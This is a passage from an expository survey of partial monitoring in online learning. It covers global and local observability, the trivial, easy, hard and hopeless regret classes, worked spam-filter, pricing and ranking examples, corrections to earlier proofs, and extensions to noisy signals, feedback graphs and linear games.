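The difference between any two such vectors, ℓ_i − ℓ_r and ℓ_j − ℓ_r, is ℓ_i − ℓ_j, so the condition covers every pair of Pareto-optimal actions and doesn't depend on the choice of r. Each row of K holds the scores for one comparison, with one entry for each action-symbol pair.

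The choice of r would matter if r could be a dominated action, such as asking in the example with the colleague. Subtracting the loss vector of asking from that of "spam" gives (−1, 0, −1), which is not in the span, so the procedure would reject a game that the filter can learn.

For some years, researchers still described the condition through the procedure. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz (2007) wrote in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring* that Hannan consistency is possible, roughly speaking, if the reward matrix is a linear function of the feedback signals "after suitable transformations of the problem". By 2012 the condition had its present name and could be stated in one line, but this shorter definition no longer treated non-exploitable actions separately.

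### All pairs or only neighbours?

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) defines a game as globally observable if, for every pair of actions i and j, ℓ_i − ℓ_j is in the span of the signals, and credits the definition to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer. Bartók and colleagues use the same wording in their classification of finite games. In their 2018 paper, Lattimore and Szepesvári require this condition only for neighbouring pairs.

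The simplest game that separates the two wordings has two outcomes, two actions and feedback that is always the same symbol. Action 1 has losses (0, 0) and action 2 has losses (1, 1/2). The only signal vector is (1, 1), and the loss difference (1, 1/2) isn't a multiple of it, so the game fails the all-pairs wording. Yet a learner who always plays action 1 has no regret, because action 1 has the lower loss under both outcomes. The learner can't tell whether action 2 would have lost 1 or 1/2, but doesn't need to know this to choose action 1.

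The game satisfies the neighbours-only wording because action 2 is dominated and there are no neighbouring pairs to check. It also passes the 2001 test because the General Algorithm would raise (1, 1/2) to (1, 1).

In the classification theorems of Bartók and colleagues, this game fits two cases. Its minimax regret should be zero because only one action is non-dominated, but also linear because the game isn't globally observable in their sense. Reading the cases in order and stopping at the first that applies would resolve this, but it wouldn't help with the spam filter with a colleague. That game has two non-dominated actions, the guesses, and no degenerate or duplicate ones. Under the all-pairs wording, its regret should be linear, but FeedExp3 with loss differences achieves regret of order T^{2/3}.

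The mistake is in the definition, not the mathematics behind it. Bartók and colleagues rely on Piccolboni and Schindelhauer for the linear lower bound, and that theorem covers games that fail the 2001 test. The filter with a colleague passes the test, so the theorem does not cover it.

Under the all-pairs wording, adding an action that the learner can ignore can also stop a game from being globally observable. A game with only one action is globally observable under any definition, because there is nothing to compare, but adding a useless second action, as in the blank-feedback game, makes it fail the all-pairs wording. Under the neighbours-only wording, adding a dominated action never has this effect, because it leaves the cells of the other actions unchanged and can only add signals.

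Lattimore and Szepesvári also changed how the theorem identifies games with zero regret. Suppose action 2 in the blank-feedback game had losses (0, 1) instead of (1, 1/2). It would tie with action 1 if the first outcome were certain, so it would be degenerate but not dominated. The game would then have two non-dominated actions, although playing action 1 would still guarantee zero regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári assign zero regret to games without neighbouring actions instead of counting non-dominated actions, which covers both versions of the game.

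Later papers use both wordings, and some use a form in between. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* and *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) state the condition only for neighbouring actions. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), which treats a more general model, states it for all pairs of Pareto-optimal actions. For finite games, the two conditions are equivalent.

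The two wordings agree if every action is Pareto-optimal. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) uses the all-pairs wording for games in which playing an action reveals the losses of a fixed set of actions. If any combination of losses can occur in such a game, each action is the only best one on some outcome, so its cell has full dimension and the action is Pareto-optimal.

Balagopalan and colleagues still used the all-pairs wording in 2026. They also assume that the game has no degenerate or duplicate actions, but they allow dominated ones, so their assumptions exclude the filter with a colleague. They therefore state their results for fewer games than the neighbours-only wording would admit. This doesn't make their regret bounds wrong, because they need the condition only as an assumption.

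### Why neighbours are enough

Checking neighbours is enough because a chain of neighbours links any two Pareto-optimal actions. To prove this, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer drew a graph with a vertex for each Pareto-optimal action and an edge between any two neighbours, and showed that it is connected. (Duplicates share a vertex, since their loss difference is zero.)

The proof uses a straight line from a point in the interior of the cell of one Pareto-optimal action, i, to a point in the interior of the cell of another, j. The set of outcome distributions is convex, so it contains the whole line. The cells cover this set, so the line passes from cell to cell until it reaches the cell of j. Whenever it crosses a shared boundary of dimension M − 2, the actions on the two sides are neighbours.

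The line might instead pass through a corner, where two cells meet in a face of dimension M − 3 or less. Moving the starting point slightly while keeping the end point in j's cell fixed can avoid this. The starting points whose lines hit any one such face form a set of dimension at most M − 2. There are finitely many such faces, and the cell of i has dimension M − 1, so it contains starting points whose lines avoid all of them.

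The loss differences along the path add up to ℓ_i − ℓ_j, so if each of them is in the span of the signals, ℓ_i − ℓ_j is too.

Suppose, for example, that a learner can take or decline each of two bets in every round. Declining both gives zero loss on every outcome, taking only the first has the loss vector a, taking only the second has b, and taking both has a + b. Assume each action is the only best one under some outcome distribution. Taking both and declining both can tie for best only if each bet has an expected loss of zero. With three outcomes, this happens at a single point in the triangle of outcome distributions, where the cells of all four actions meet, so taking both and declining both aren't neighbours.

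A line from the cell of "decline both" to the cell of "take both" might run through that point. After a small shift, it goes through the cell of "take only the first" or "take only the second" instead. On the route through "take only the first", the loss differences are a and then b. A learner who can estimate what each bet loses can add the two estimates and needs no separate way to evaluate the pair. The scores also add up along the path, so comparing distant actions may require larger scores than comparing neighbours.

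Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's proof of the linear lower bound used the path argument to find a neighbouring pair whose loss difference lies outside the span. Their proof therefore already included the restriction to neighbours, 17 years before Lattimore and Szepesvári put it in the definition.

### What the other actions contribute

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that the signals from dominated, degenerate and duplicate actions can make an otherwise hopeless game learnable. Deleting an action that isn't Pareto-optimal never lowers the minimax regret, because the benchmark stays the same while the learner has fewer options.

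A dominated action, such as asking the colleague, or answering "don't know" when its loss c is above 1/2, can contribute only information. When c is exactly 1/2, "don't know" is degenerate, and it is again the filter's only source of information. Its loss vector (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between those of the two guesses, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Bartók and colleagues proved that, in general, if an action is optimal wherever two neighbours tie for best, its loss vector is a weighted average of theirs. The difference between its loss vector and either neighbour's is then a multiple of the difference between the two neighbours' loss vectors, so it is in the span whenever the neighbours' difference is. Other degenerate actions may lack this property, such as the one with losses (0, 1) in the blank-feedback game.

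A duplicate never adds a new loss difference to check, but it can add signals. Suppose the filter has no "don't know" answer but has two versions of the answer "spam". One deletes the email, and the other first shows it to the user, who reports whether it was spam. If both versions have the losses (0, 1), they are duplicates. Only the second produces the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), so removing it as redundant would make the game hopeless.

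Sometimes the learner needs both duplicates. With three outcomes, one duplicate might give feedback (a, b, b) and the other (a, a, b). The first separates outcome 1 from the rest and the second separates outcome 3, so the signals from either one span only two dimensions. Together they span all three, so the game is globally observable whatever the losses are.

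## What separates the learnable games from one another?

Every globally observable game is learnable, but some take longer to learn than others. In some, the minimax regret grows like √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. In others it grows like T^{2/3}, which is 10,000. Regret grows at the higher rate when the learner has to play a clearly bad action to compare two good ones, instead of playing only actions that are about as good.

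Together with the two extreme cases, this gives four classes of finite games:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no neighbouring actions | 0 |
| Easy | locally observable, with neighbouring actions | order √T |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | order T^{2/3} |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | order T |

No finite game has a rate in between, such as ln T or T^{0.6}. In a trivial game, one action is optimal under every outcome distribution, so a learner who always plays it has no regret. Conversely, Antos and colleagues proved that if a game's minimax regret is zero for even one horizon T, the game is trivial and its regret is zero for every horizon.

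### Local observability

Let i and j be neighbouring actions. Their *neighbourhood action set* consists of the actions that are optimal wherever i and j are both optimal, that is, every k with C_i ∩ C_j ⊆ C_k. It includes i and j. Any other member is a duplicate of one of them or a degenerate action whose loss vector is a weighted average of theirs.

The pair is locally observable if ℓ_i − ℓ_j is a linear combination of the rows of the signal matrices S_k with k in this set. This means that the scores v(k, σ) must be zero for every action k outside the set. Equivalently, no shift w that is invisible to the actions in the set may change the loss difference between i and j. A game is locally observable if all its neighbouring pairs are.

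Full-information games meet the condition because each action reveals the outcome. Bandit games meet it because ℓ_i is a linear combination of the rows of S_i alone, with each row weighted by the loss its symbol represents.

A rough calculation explains the two rates. Suppose i or j is the best action and their expected losses differ by Δ. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better, and if it never does, its regret is at most TΔ. Every action in the neighbourhood set has an expected loss between those of i and j, so each observation from one of them adds at most Δ to the regret, and together the observations add about 1/Δ. The opponent maximizes regret by setting 1/Δ equal to TΔ, which gives Δ = 1/√T and regret of order √T.

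If the learner has to go outside the set, each observation adds a fixed amount to the regret, however small Δ is. As in the label-efficient game, the opponent does best by choosing Δ of order T^{−1/3}, which makes the regret of order T^{2/3}.

### What a question costs the spam filter

Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam-filtering game changes class as c, the loss from answering "don't know", increases. It is trivial at c = 0, easy for 0 < c ≤ 1/2, and hard for c > 1/2. Without the "don't know" action, it is hopeless.

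When c is between 0 and 1/2, "don't know" belongs to both neighbouring pairs and reveals the outcome, so both pairs are locally observable. At c = 1/2, the two guesses become neighbours. "Don't know" ties with both of them when half the emails are spam, so it belongs to their neighbourhood set. For any larger c, "don't know" is worse than both guesses at that point, so the set contains only the guesses, which reveal nothing.

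The rate jumps at c = 1/2, but the regret over a fixed number of emails does not. At c = 0.51, a question adds only 0.01 to the expected loss when the guesses tie. Repeating the rough calculation with an extra loss of c − 1/2 per question gives regret of order (c − 1/2)^{1/3}T^{2/3}. This exceeds √T only when T is above about 1/(c − 1/2)², or 10,000 emails for c = 0.51. Over fewer emails, the filter's regret is about the same as in the easy game.

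### Why pricing is hard

In dynamic pricing, the seller loses c when a buyer refuses and otherwise loses the difference between the buyer's limit and the price. For possible limits 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the loss vectors of prices 1 and 3 are

ℓ_1 = (0, 1, 2, 3, …) and ℓ_3 = (c, c, 0, 1, …),

so

ℓ_3 − ℓ_1 = (c, c − 1, −2, −2, …).

As in the game with three prices, every signal from prices 1 and 3 has equal first and second entries, but the first two entries of the difference between their loss vectors, c and c − 1, are never equal. The two prices are neighbours, and when c > 0 no other price's loss vector is a weighted average of theirs, so the pair is not locally observable. Bartók and colleagues use this pair to show that the game is hard.

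Consecutive prices are easier to compare. For prices 2 and 3, the difference is (0, c, −1, −1, …). The seller can recover it by scoring −c when a buyer refuses price 2, c when a buyer refuses price 3, −1 when a buyer accepts price 3, and 0 when a buyer accepts price 2. For a buyer with limit 1, who refuses both, the scores add up to zero, which matches the first entry of the difference.

Offering price 2 just to compare prices 1 and 3 can be expensive. With three prices, c = 2, and buyers split evenly between a limit of 1 and a limit of 3, prices 1 and 3 each lose 1 per buyer on average, while price 2 loses 1.5.

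The problem doesn't arise in some markets. With these three prices, prices 1 and 3 can tie for best only if at least a third of buyers have limit 1. Otherwise price 2 is better than both. Bartók and colleagues proved that, against a stochastic opponent whose distribution stays away from the boundaries between locally unobservable pairs, their algorithm has regret of order √T up to a logarithmic factor. A seller in a market where at most 30% of buyers have limit 1 would therefore get the faster rate, without having to know the 30% bound in advance.

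### Two worlds that take time to tell apart

The lower bound for hard games resembles the one for hopeless games, but the opponent has to keep its two distributions close together. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's version of the proof, i and j are neighbouring actions that are not locally observable, and p is the centre of their shared boundary. Some shift w is invisible to every action in their neighbourhood set but changes the difference between the losses of i and j. With w scaled so that ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ = 1, the opponent draws outcomes from either p + Δw or p − Δw for a small Δ > 0.

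An action in the neighbourhood set gives the learner no information about which distribution it faces. Its excess losses under the two distributions add up to Δ, so it can't be good under both. An action outside the set may be informative, but under p it loses at least a fixed amount β more than i and j. For small Δ, it still loses at least β/2 more than the best action under either distribution.

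Let n be the expected number of times the learner plays outside the set under one of the distributions. Each such play adds at most CΔ² to the relative entropy between the learner's records in the two cases, where C depends only on the game. The two regrets then add up to at least

(β/2)n + (TΔ/8) e^(−CΔ²n).

The opponent chooses Δ of order T^{−1/3}. If n is larger than T^{2/3}, the first term is of order T^{2/3}. If n is smaller, CΔ²n is bounded, so the exponential factor stays above a positive constant and the second term is of order T^{2/3}.

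In a hopeless game, no action reveals the shift, so exploration doesn't help and the opponent can keep Δ fixed. In a hard game, the learner can always detect the shift by playing informative actions that add to its regret, and a fixed Δ would give it time to do so.

In the pricing game, suppose the limits 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, so that prices 1 and 3 tie. If the opponent moves 0.01 of probability from limit 2 to limit 1, price 1 becomes better by 0.01 per buyer, and the opposite move makes price 3 better by the same amount. In both cases everyone accepts price 1 and 55% refuse price 3, so the seller can tell the cases apart only by offering price 2, which 36% of buyers refuse in the first case and 34% in the second.

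The seller has to offer price 2 to roughly 9,000 buyers to be about 98% sure which case it is in. Each of these offers loses about 0.055 more than the best price would, averaged over the two cases, so together they lose about 500 more. Choosing the wrong price loses only 0.01 per buyer, so that mistake would take 50,000 buyers to lose as much. If the opponent moved half as much probability, the seller would need four times as many offers.

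### From two outcomes to all finite games

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked in 2006 which games allow a rate faster than T^{2/3}. Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári gave the first general answer in 2010, for games with two outcomes, and Antos joined them for the 2013 journal version. They remove duplicate actions, keeping an informative copy where there is one, and list the Pareto-optimal actions in order of their loss on the first outcome, so that neighbours are consecutive entries. The game is easy if no two consecutive actions are both uninformative. Apple tasting is easy because testing an apple reveals the outcome, and its √T rate was apparently new. The theorem did not cover games with an informative degenerate action, such as the spam filter at c = 1/2, whose rate was then unknown.

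In 2011 Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári introduced local observability. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, they proved that it gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the opponent is stochastic. In that setting, the learner can keep a running estimate of each loss difference, with a margin of error, and stop considering an action once the estimates rule it out.

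This method needs a safeguard in hard games. If the opponent picks a distribution where prices 1 and 3 tie exactly, the seller will never learn which is better and could keep offering price 2 forever to find out. Bartók and colleagues therefore limit how often their algorithm may play an action purely for information, with a limit that grows roughly like T^{2/3}.

The 2011 paper conjectured that the same rate holds against an adversary. In *No Internal Regret via Neighborhood Watch*, Foster and Rakhlin (2012) set out to prove this with an algorithm that makes only local comparisons. This is difficult because the learner can compare neighbouring actions with little regret, but the best action may be many steps away from the ones it is playing.

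Their algorithm runs a separate exponential-weights learner for each action k, which chooses between k and its neighbours. Let Q(k, a) be the probability that it chooses a. The algorithm then finds an overall distribution P such that

P(a) = Σ_k P(k) Q(k, a) for every action a.

In other words, drawing an action k from P and letting k's local learner replace it gives an action that again has distribution P.

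This works for two reasons. First, if action k is worse than the best action, some neighbour of k is better than k by at least a fixed fraction of the gap. So a learner that would have gained little by swapping its actions for neighbours also has small regret against the best action overall. Second, since P(a) is at least P(k)Q(k, a), the algorithm plays a at least as often as it relies on the comparison between k and a. This limits the noise without the heavy forced exploration that FeedExp3 needs.

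The title refers to *internal regret*, which measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every play of action i with some other action j. If internal regret is small for every pair of actions, ordinary regret is also small.

Bartók and colleagues combined these results in a 2014 journal paper. They classified all games against stochastic opponents, but against adversarial opponents they classified only games without degenerate or duplicate actions.

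### The missing games and the errors

Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap in 2018. The original algorithm plays degenerate actions only through forced exploration. If those actions provide essential information, this is too rare for regret of order √T. Their NeighborhoodWatch2 adds a step that moves probability from two neighbours to a degenerate action between them. In the spam game at c = 1/2, moving a probability of 0.1 from each guess to "don't know" gives the filter more labels without changing its expected loss.

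Simply adding the degenerate actions to the local learners would not work. Such an action only helps compare the two neighbours on either side of it, so the algorithm shouldn't play it much more often than the less likely of the two. Otherwise the estimates can become too noisy for the proof to hold.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also found mistakes in earlier proofs. The most important was in the step from neighbours to the best action overall, where Foster and Rakhlin, and later the 2014 synthesis, exchanged an expectation and a maximum. The exchange fails because the replacements that would have helped the learner most depend on its random draws, and the expected value of the best of several quantities can be larger than the best of their expected values. For example, if two independent bets each win or lose 1 with equal probability, each has an expected gain of zero, but the better of the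 two results is 1/2 on average. Lattimore and Szepesvári instead bound the gains from all replacement rules simultaneously with high probability, which adds only a term of order √T.

The analysis of Bartók's 2013 algorithm for a subclass of easy games had a similar flaw. It combined bounds that held only in expectation as if they held with high probability.

The third mistake was in the T^{2/3} lower bound. The 2014 proof chose a shift that could not be detected by playing actions i and j, but might be detected by playing the duplicate and degenerate actions in their neighbourhood set. Playing one of those could then reveal the shift at almost no extra loss, and the argument would fail. The proof above fixes this by choosing a shift that cannot be detected by playing any action in the set.

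None of these corrections changed the four rates. Lattimore and Szepesvári thought the two errors in the upper bounds could probably be fixed within the original approach, though the arguments would become even more complicated.

### Smaller constants

The 2018 theorem still allowed logarithmic factors in the rate for easy games. Its constant could also be very large, because the bound divides by the fixed fraction that links a neighbour's advantage to that of the best action. This fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero even in games with few actions and outcomes, for example when two neighbours have nearly identical losses.

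Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, removed the logarithm in T. For easy games without degenerate actions, they also removed the dependence on that fraction. They suppose that the opponent draws the whole outcome sequence from a distribution the learner knows, and prove that the regret against the worst such distribution equals the minimax regret. A regret bound that holds for every such distribution therefore also bounds the minimax regret.

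The proof compares each round's regret with the information gained. In the simplest version, suppose the expected regret in each round is at most √(βI), where I is the information gained in that round about which action is best in hindsight. The total information can't exceed ln N, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total regret is at most √(βT ln N). The drawback is that the proof shows a good strategy exists but doesn't provide one.

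Exploration by optimisation does. In each round, this algorithm chooses a distribution over actions and a set of scores together, so as to minimise the sum of two quantities: the extra loss from exploring and the harm from noisy estimates. If V is the largest value this minimum can take, suitably scaled by the learning rate η, then the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηTV.

The class of the game determines V. It is at most 1/2 with full information and N/2 in bandit games. In easy games without degenerate or duplicate actions, it is at most 3N³m², where m is the largest number of symbols any action can produce. For a suitable η, the regret is then at most

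2N^{3/2} m √(3T ln N).

In hard games, the bound on V grows like 1/√η as η shrinks, and the best choice of η gives regret of order T^{2/3}. Lattimore and Szepesvári thus have one algorithm for all the learnable classes.

For the spam filter at c = 1/4, with three actions and two symbols, the bound is about 38,000 over a million emails. It doesn't depend on how similar the actions are, but with degenerate or duplicate actions the constants may grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári believe this growth is unavoidable.

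Even without such actions, an easy game can require large scores. Their 2018 paper has a family of two-action games that shows why:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feedback of action 1 | a | b | b | c |
| Feedback of action 2 | a | a | b | b |

The loss difference is (1, −1, 1, −1). Outcomes 1 and 2 look the same under action 2, so the scores for symbols a and b of action 1 must differ by 2. Because of outcomes 3 and 4, the scores for b and c must differ by another 2. If the pattern is extended to F symbols, the range of scores grows to 2(F − 1). For large T, the minimax regret in these games is at least (F − 1)√T/45, so the larger scores reflect real difficulty and not just a weak proof.

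### When the learner doesn't know its opponent

Some algorithms achieve lower regret when the opponent is stochastic while keeping their guarantee against an adversary. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* gives such algorithms for both easy and hard games, as long as the game has no degenerate or duplicate actions and only one action is optimal against the stochastic opponent.

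Let Δ be the smallest gap in expected loss between the best action and any other. Leaving out factors that depend only on the game, the guarantees are:

| Class | Stochastic opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (ln T)/Δ | √(T ln T) |
| Hard | (ln T)/Δ² | T^{2/3}(ln T)^{1/3} |

The powers of Δ differ because each observation can add more regret in hard games than in easy ones. In both classes, the learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to identify the best action, but in easy games each observation can add as little as Δ to the regret. If Δ = 0.01, the bound for hard games is a hundred times larger, ignoring the omitted factors.

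The guarantees also degrade gradually if the opponent is mostly stochastic but corrupts some outcomes. If R is the regret bound for the purely stochastic case and C measures the total corruption, the additional regret is of order √(CR) in easy games and (C²R)^{1/3} in hard ones.

Local observability again improves the rate in the games with side information that Balagopalan and colleagues study. When the side information is drawn independently in each round, their bound for locally observable games grows like √T, apart from logarithms and a factor for how hard it is to predict outcomes from the side information.

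### Ranking with feedback on the top results

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) uses these tests to classify a practical problem. In each round, a system ranks the same d items, some of which are relevant. It learns the relevance of only the first k items in its ranking, because human assessments are expensive. There are d! actions and 2^d outcomes, so with ten items the loss matrix has 3,628,800 rows and 1,024 columns. The game's structure makes it possible to classify it without comparing matrix ranks, which would be impractical at this size.

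One common loss counts the pairs in which an irrelevant item is ranked above a relevant one. Zhang and Tewari show that two rankings are neighbours under this loss exactly when they differ by swapping two adjacent items, a and b. The neighbourhood set contains only these two rankings. To compare them, the learner needs to find out which of a and b is relevant more often.

If a and b are in positions k + 1 and k + 2, neither ranking reveals anything about them. This can happen whenever k is at most d − 2, so the game is then not locally observable. For these k, the minimax regret is of order T^{2/3}, because earlier work had shown that the game is globally observable for every k. If k = d − 1, only the last position is hidden. Even when the swap involves the last two positions, one ranking reveals a and the other reveals b, so the regret is of order √T. With ten items, the system therefore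 needs feedback on nine of them to get the faster rate. The same holds for discounted cumulative gain, a measure that gives relevant items more credit the higher they are ranked.

For Precision@n, which counts the relevant items among the first n, the minimax regret is of order √T for every k, even k = 1, where the system sees the relevance of only the top item. The order within the first n positions doesn't affect the loss, so each ranking has many duplicates with the same loss. The system can therefore check any of its first n items by moving it to the top, without increasing the loss.

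The 2014 classification didn't cover this game because of the duplicates, so Zhang and Tewari relied on the 2018 completion. The duplicates also make the game manageable, because with feedback on the top item only, the system has to choose only a set of n items and which of them to put first. For ten items and n = 3, this leaves 360 actions out of more than 3.6 million. Running NeighborhoodWatch2 on the reduced game gives regret of order √T, and for fixed n, the computation in each round is polynomial in the number of items.

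## Does the dividing line hold beyond finite games with fixed signals?

The four classes cover games with finitely many actions and outcomes, where the same action and outcome always produce the same symbol. Many problems break one of these assumptions because tests can give wrong results, losses can take any value in a range, or a machine can have a continuous dial. The jump in regret from T^{2/3} to T remains as long as the losses and signals depend linearly on an unknown vector with a fixed number of entries. Without that structure, regret can grow like any power of T between √T and T.

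### Signals that are sometimes wrong

To allow for noisy feedback, let the entry of S_k in row σ and column y be the probability that action k produces symbol σ when the outcome is y, instead of just 0 or 1. The symbol is drawn at random, independently in each round, so the opponent controls only the outcome. The columns of S_k still sum to 1, and S_k p is still the distribution of symbols when the outcome has distribution p.

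Global observability needs no new wording, and both halves of the theorem carry over. If a shift w satisfies S_k w = 0 for every action k, the learner sees the same symbol frequencies under p + εw and p − εw, so the lower bound is unchanged. If the condition holds, there are scores with

Σ_k Σ_σ v(k, σ) S_k(σ, y) = L(i, y) − L(j, y) for every outcome y.

Dividing the observed score by the action's probability again gives an unbiased estimate, where the average is now over the random symbol as well as the learner's choice. The regret is therefore still either at most of order T^{2/3} or of order T.

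What changes is how large the scores can get. Take the spam filter with c = 1, and suppose that "don't know" sends the email to a colleague who labels it correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. The signal matrix of asking is then:

| Colleague's label | Email is spam | Email is not spam |
|---|---|---|
| "spam" | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 − δ |
| "not spam" | 1/2 − δ | 1/2 + δ |

The loss difference between the two guesses is (−1, 1). If the filter scores −x for the label "spam" and x for "not spam", the average score is −2δx for a spam email and 2δx for a legitimate one. These averages match the loss difference when x = 1/(2δ). No other choice that matches it has a smaller maximum absolute score, because the scores for the two labels must differ by 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, the filter scores each label as −50 or 50, although the true difference is −1 or 1.

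Now suppose the share of spam is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The colleague then answers "spam" with probability 1/2 + 2δε or 1/2 − 2δε, respectively, so the filter needs on the order of 1/(δε)² labels to tell the two cases apart. Each label adds about 1/2 to the regret, while guessing without enough labels can add regret of order εT. The opponent balances the two amounts by choosing ε of order (δ²T)^{−1/3}, which makes the regret of order (T/δ)^{2/3}.

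When adjusted for the weaker labels, the earlier proof for the label-efficient game gives a lower bound of about (3/8)(T/(2δ))^{2/3} once T is at least 2/δ². FeedExp3 with loss differences achieves the same order because its upper bound grows as the 2/3 power of the largest score.

This regret is smaller than T only when T is larger than 1/δ². Leaving out constants:

| δ | Score, 1/(2δ) | Rounds before learning shows, 1/δ² | (T/δ)^{2/3} for a million emails |
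|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | none | never | linear regret |

At δ = 0, both rows of the signal matrix are (1/2, 1/2), a multiple of the all-ones vector, and the game is hopeless. For any other δ, the average regret tends to zero. A colleague who is usually wrong is just as useful as one who is usually right, because the filter can reverse the labels. The growth rate therefore still jumps at δ = 0, but at a fixed horizon T the regret rises gradually to order T as δ approaches 0. The numbers of actions and outcomes limit how large the scores need to be when signals are fixed, but with random signals a game with three actions and two outcomes can require scores of any size.

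### Feedback graphs

In a feedback-graph game, an outcome assigns each action a loss, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many outcomes. A graph on the actions determines the feedback. An arrow from action i to action j means that playing i reveals the loss of j, and an arrow from i to itself means that playing i reveals its own loss.

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* calls an action observable if at least one arrow points to it. An observable action is strongly observable if it has an arrow to itself or arrows from all the other actions, and weakly observable otherwise. The least observable action determines the class of the whole graph:

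| Graph | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | every action is strongly observable | √(αT) |
| Weakly observable | every action is observable, but at least one only weakly | D^{1/3}T^{2/3} |
| Unobservable | some action has no arrow to it | order T |

The first two rates omit logarithmic factors, and the theorem assumes at least two actions and T ≥ N³. α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them, and D is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all weakly observable actions.

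An action without incoming arrows makes the game hopeless. Suppose this action always loses 0 or always loses 1, while every other action always loses 1/2. The learner sees the same feedback in both cases. If it plays the hidden action n times on average, its regret is (T − n)/2 in the first case and n/2 in the second, so one of them is at least T/4.

The boundary between the other two classes matches local observability. Suppose neither action i nor action j has an arrow to i, so playing them doesn't reveal i's loss. To compare i with j, the learner must play a third action, which may be much worse than both, and this leads to the rate T^{2/3}. If i and j each reveal the other's loss, the learner needs no third action, even if neither reveals its own.

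In one example, a police officer chooses one of N places to stand each day. Criminals who spot the officer go away unnoticed, so the officer later learns about crimes at the other places but never finds out whether being at the chosen place prevented one. Even so, the regret is at most 5√(T ln N), the same order as with full information.

Small changes to a graph can change its class. Starting from full information, removing one action's arrow to itself and an arrow to it from one other action raises the regret from order √T to order T^{2/3}. Similarly, a bandit game with an extra action that reveals all losses has regret of order √(NT), but if one of the ordinary actions stops revealing its own loss, the rate becomes T^{2/3}, with no power of N. The two rates are equal at T = N³, where the theorem starts to apply, so the change matters only in longer games. With 100 actions, this point is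 at a million rounds, where both expressions equal 10,000.

The algorithm for these games is again exponential weights with some forced exploration. It estimates the loss of action i by dividing the observed loss by the total probability of playing an action that reveals i. In weakly observable graphs, it explores only with the D actions that reveal the rest. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a greedy method finds one whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

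### Linear games

Linear partial monitoring allows more general signals. Each action i has a known feature vector x_i with d entries and a known observation matrix B_i. A learner that plays action i loses ⟨x_i, θ⟩, where θ is a hidden vector, and observes B_iᵀθ, usually with noise. In a linear bandit, B_i = x_i, so the learner sees a noisy version of its own loss.

Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, call a game globally observable if

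x_i − x_j ∈ span of the columns of all the matrices B_k, for every pair of actions i and j.

This is the span condition for finite games, with features in place of loss vectors. They prove the same four rates, 0, √T, T^{2/3} and T, up to logarithmic factors, for games with finitely many actions and a hidden vector that stays fixed during play.

A finite game against a stochastic opponent can be written in this form by setting x_i = ℓ_i, B_i = S_iᵀ and θ = p, but neither classification follows from the other because they allow different hidden vectors. Suppose action 1 has the loss vector (0, 0), action 2 has (1, 1), and neither gives any information. If θ must be a probability distribution, the loss of action 2 is always 1, so playing action 1 gives zero regret. If θ can be any vector of length at most 1, the loss of action 2 can be negative, and the game is hopeless.

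*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making Algorithms, Regret Bounds and Applications* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) removes this mismatch by including the set of possible hidden vectors in the condition. The learner then has to compare only Pareto-optimal actions, and only along directions in which two possible hidden vectors can differ. The model also covers random signals, because the difference between the symbol that appears and its probability can be treated as noise.

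Knowledge about the opponent can therefore make a hopeless game learnable. For example, the game with losses from 1 to 6 becomes learnable if the learner knows that outcome 6 never occurs, even though the matrices are the same.

The linear theory also measures how close a game is to being hopeless. The *alignment constant* is

κ = max_v max_{i,j} min_k ⟨x_i − x_j, v⟩² / ‖B_kᵀv‖²,

where v is a possible change in the hidden vector. The numerator is the squared effect of the change on a loss difference, and the denominator is its squared effect on the signals from action k. If some change affects a loss difference but no signal, κ is infinite. Otherwise, the regret bound for globally observable games grows like κ^{1/3}T^{2/3}, apart from logarithms and factors for the dimension.

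For the filter with the unreliable colleague, the only direction to check is v = (1, −1). It changes the loss difference between the guesses by 2 and each label probability by 2δ, so κ = 4/(8δ²) = 1/(2δ²). The bound is again of order (T/δ)^{2/3}.

These results assume a fixed hidden vector. Di Gennaro and colleagues let an adversary choose a new one each round from a convex set that contains a small ball around zero. They prove lower bounds with the same three nonzero rates, up to logarithms, and match the first two with a simple version of exploration by optimisation. Their theorem doesn't cover finite games, because the hidden vectors there are probability distributions, and no set of probability distributions contains a ball around zero.

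In one of their examples, each action reveals ε times its own loss plus 1 − ε times the average loss of all N actions. Subtracting two actions' observations and dividing by ε gives the difference between their losses, so the game is locally observable for any ε > 0. The regret is of order (1/ε)√(NT), up to logarithmic factors, so a weaker signal slows learning but doesn't change the power of T, as with the unreliable colleague.

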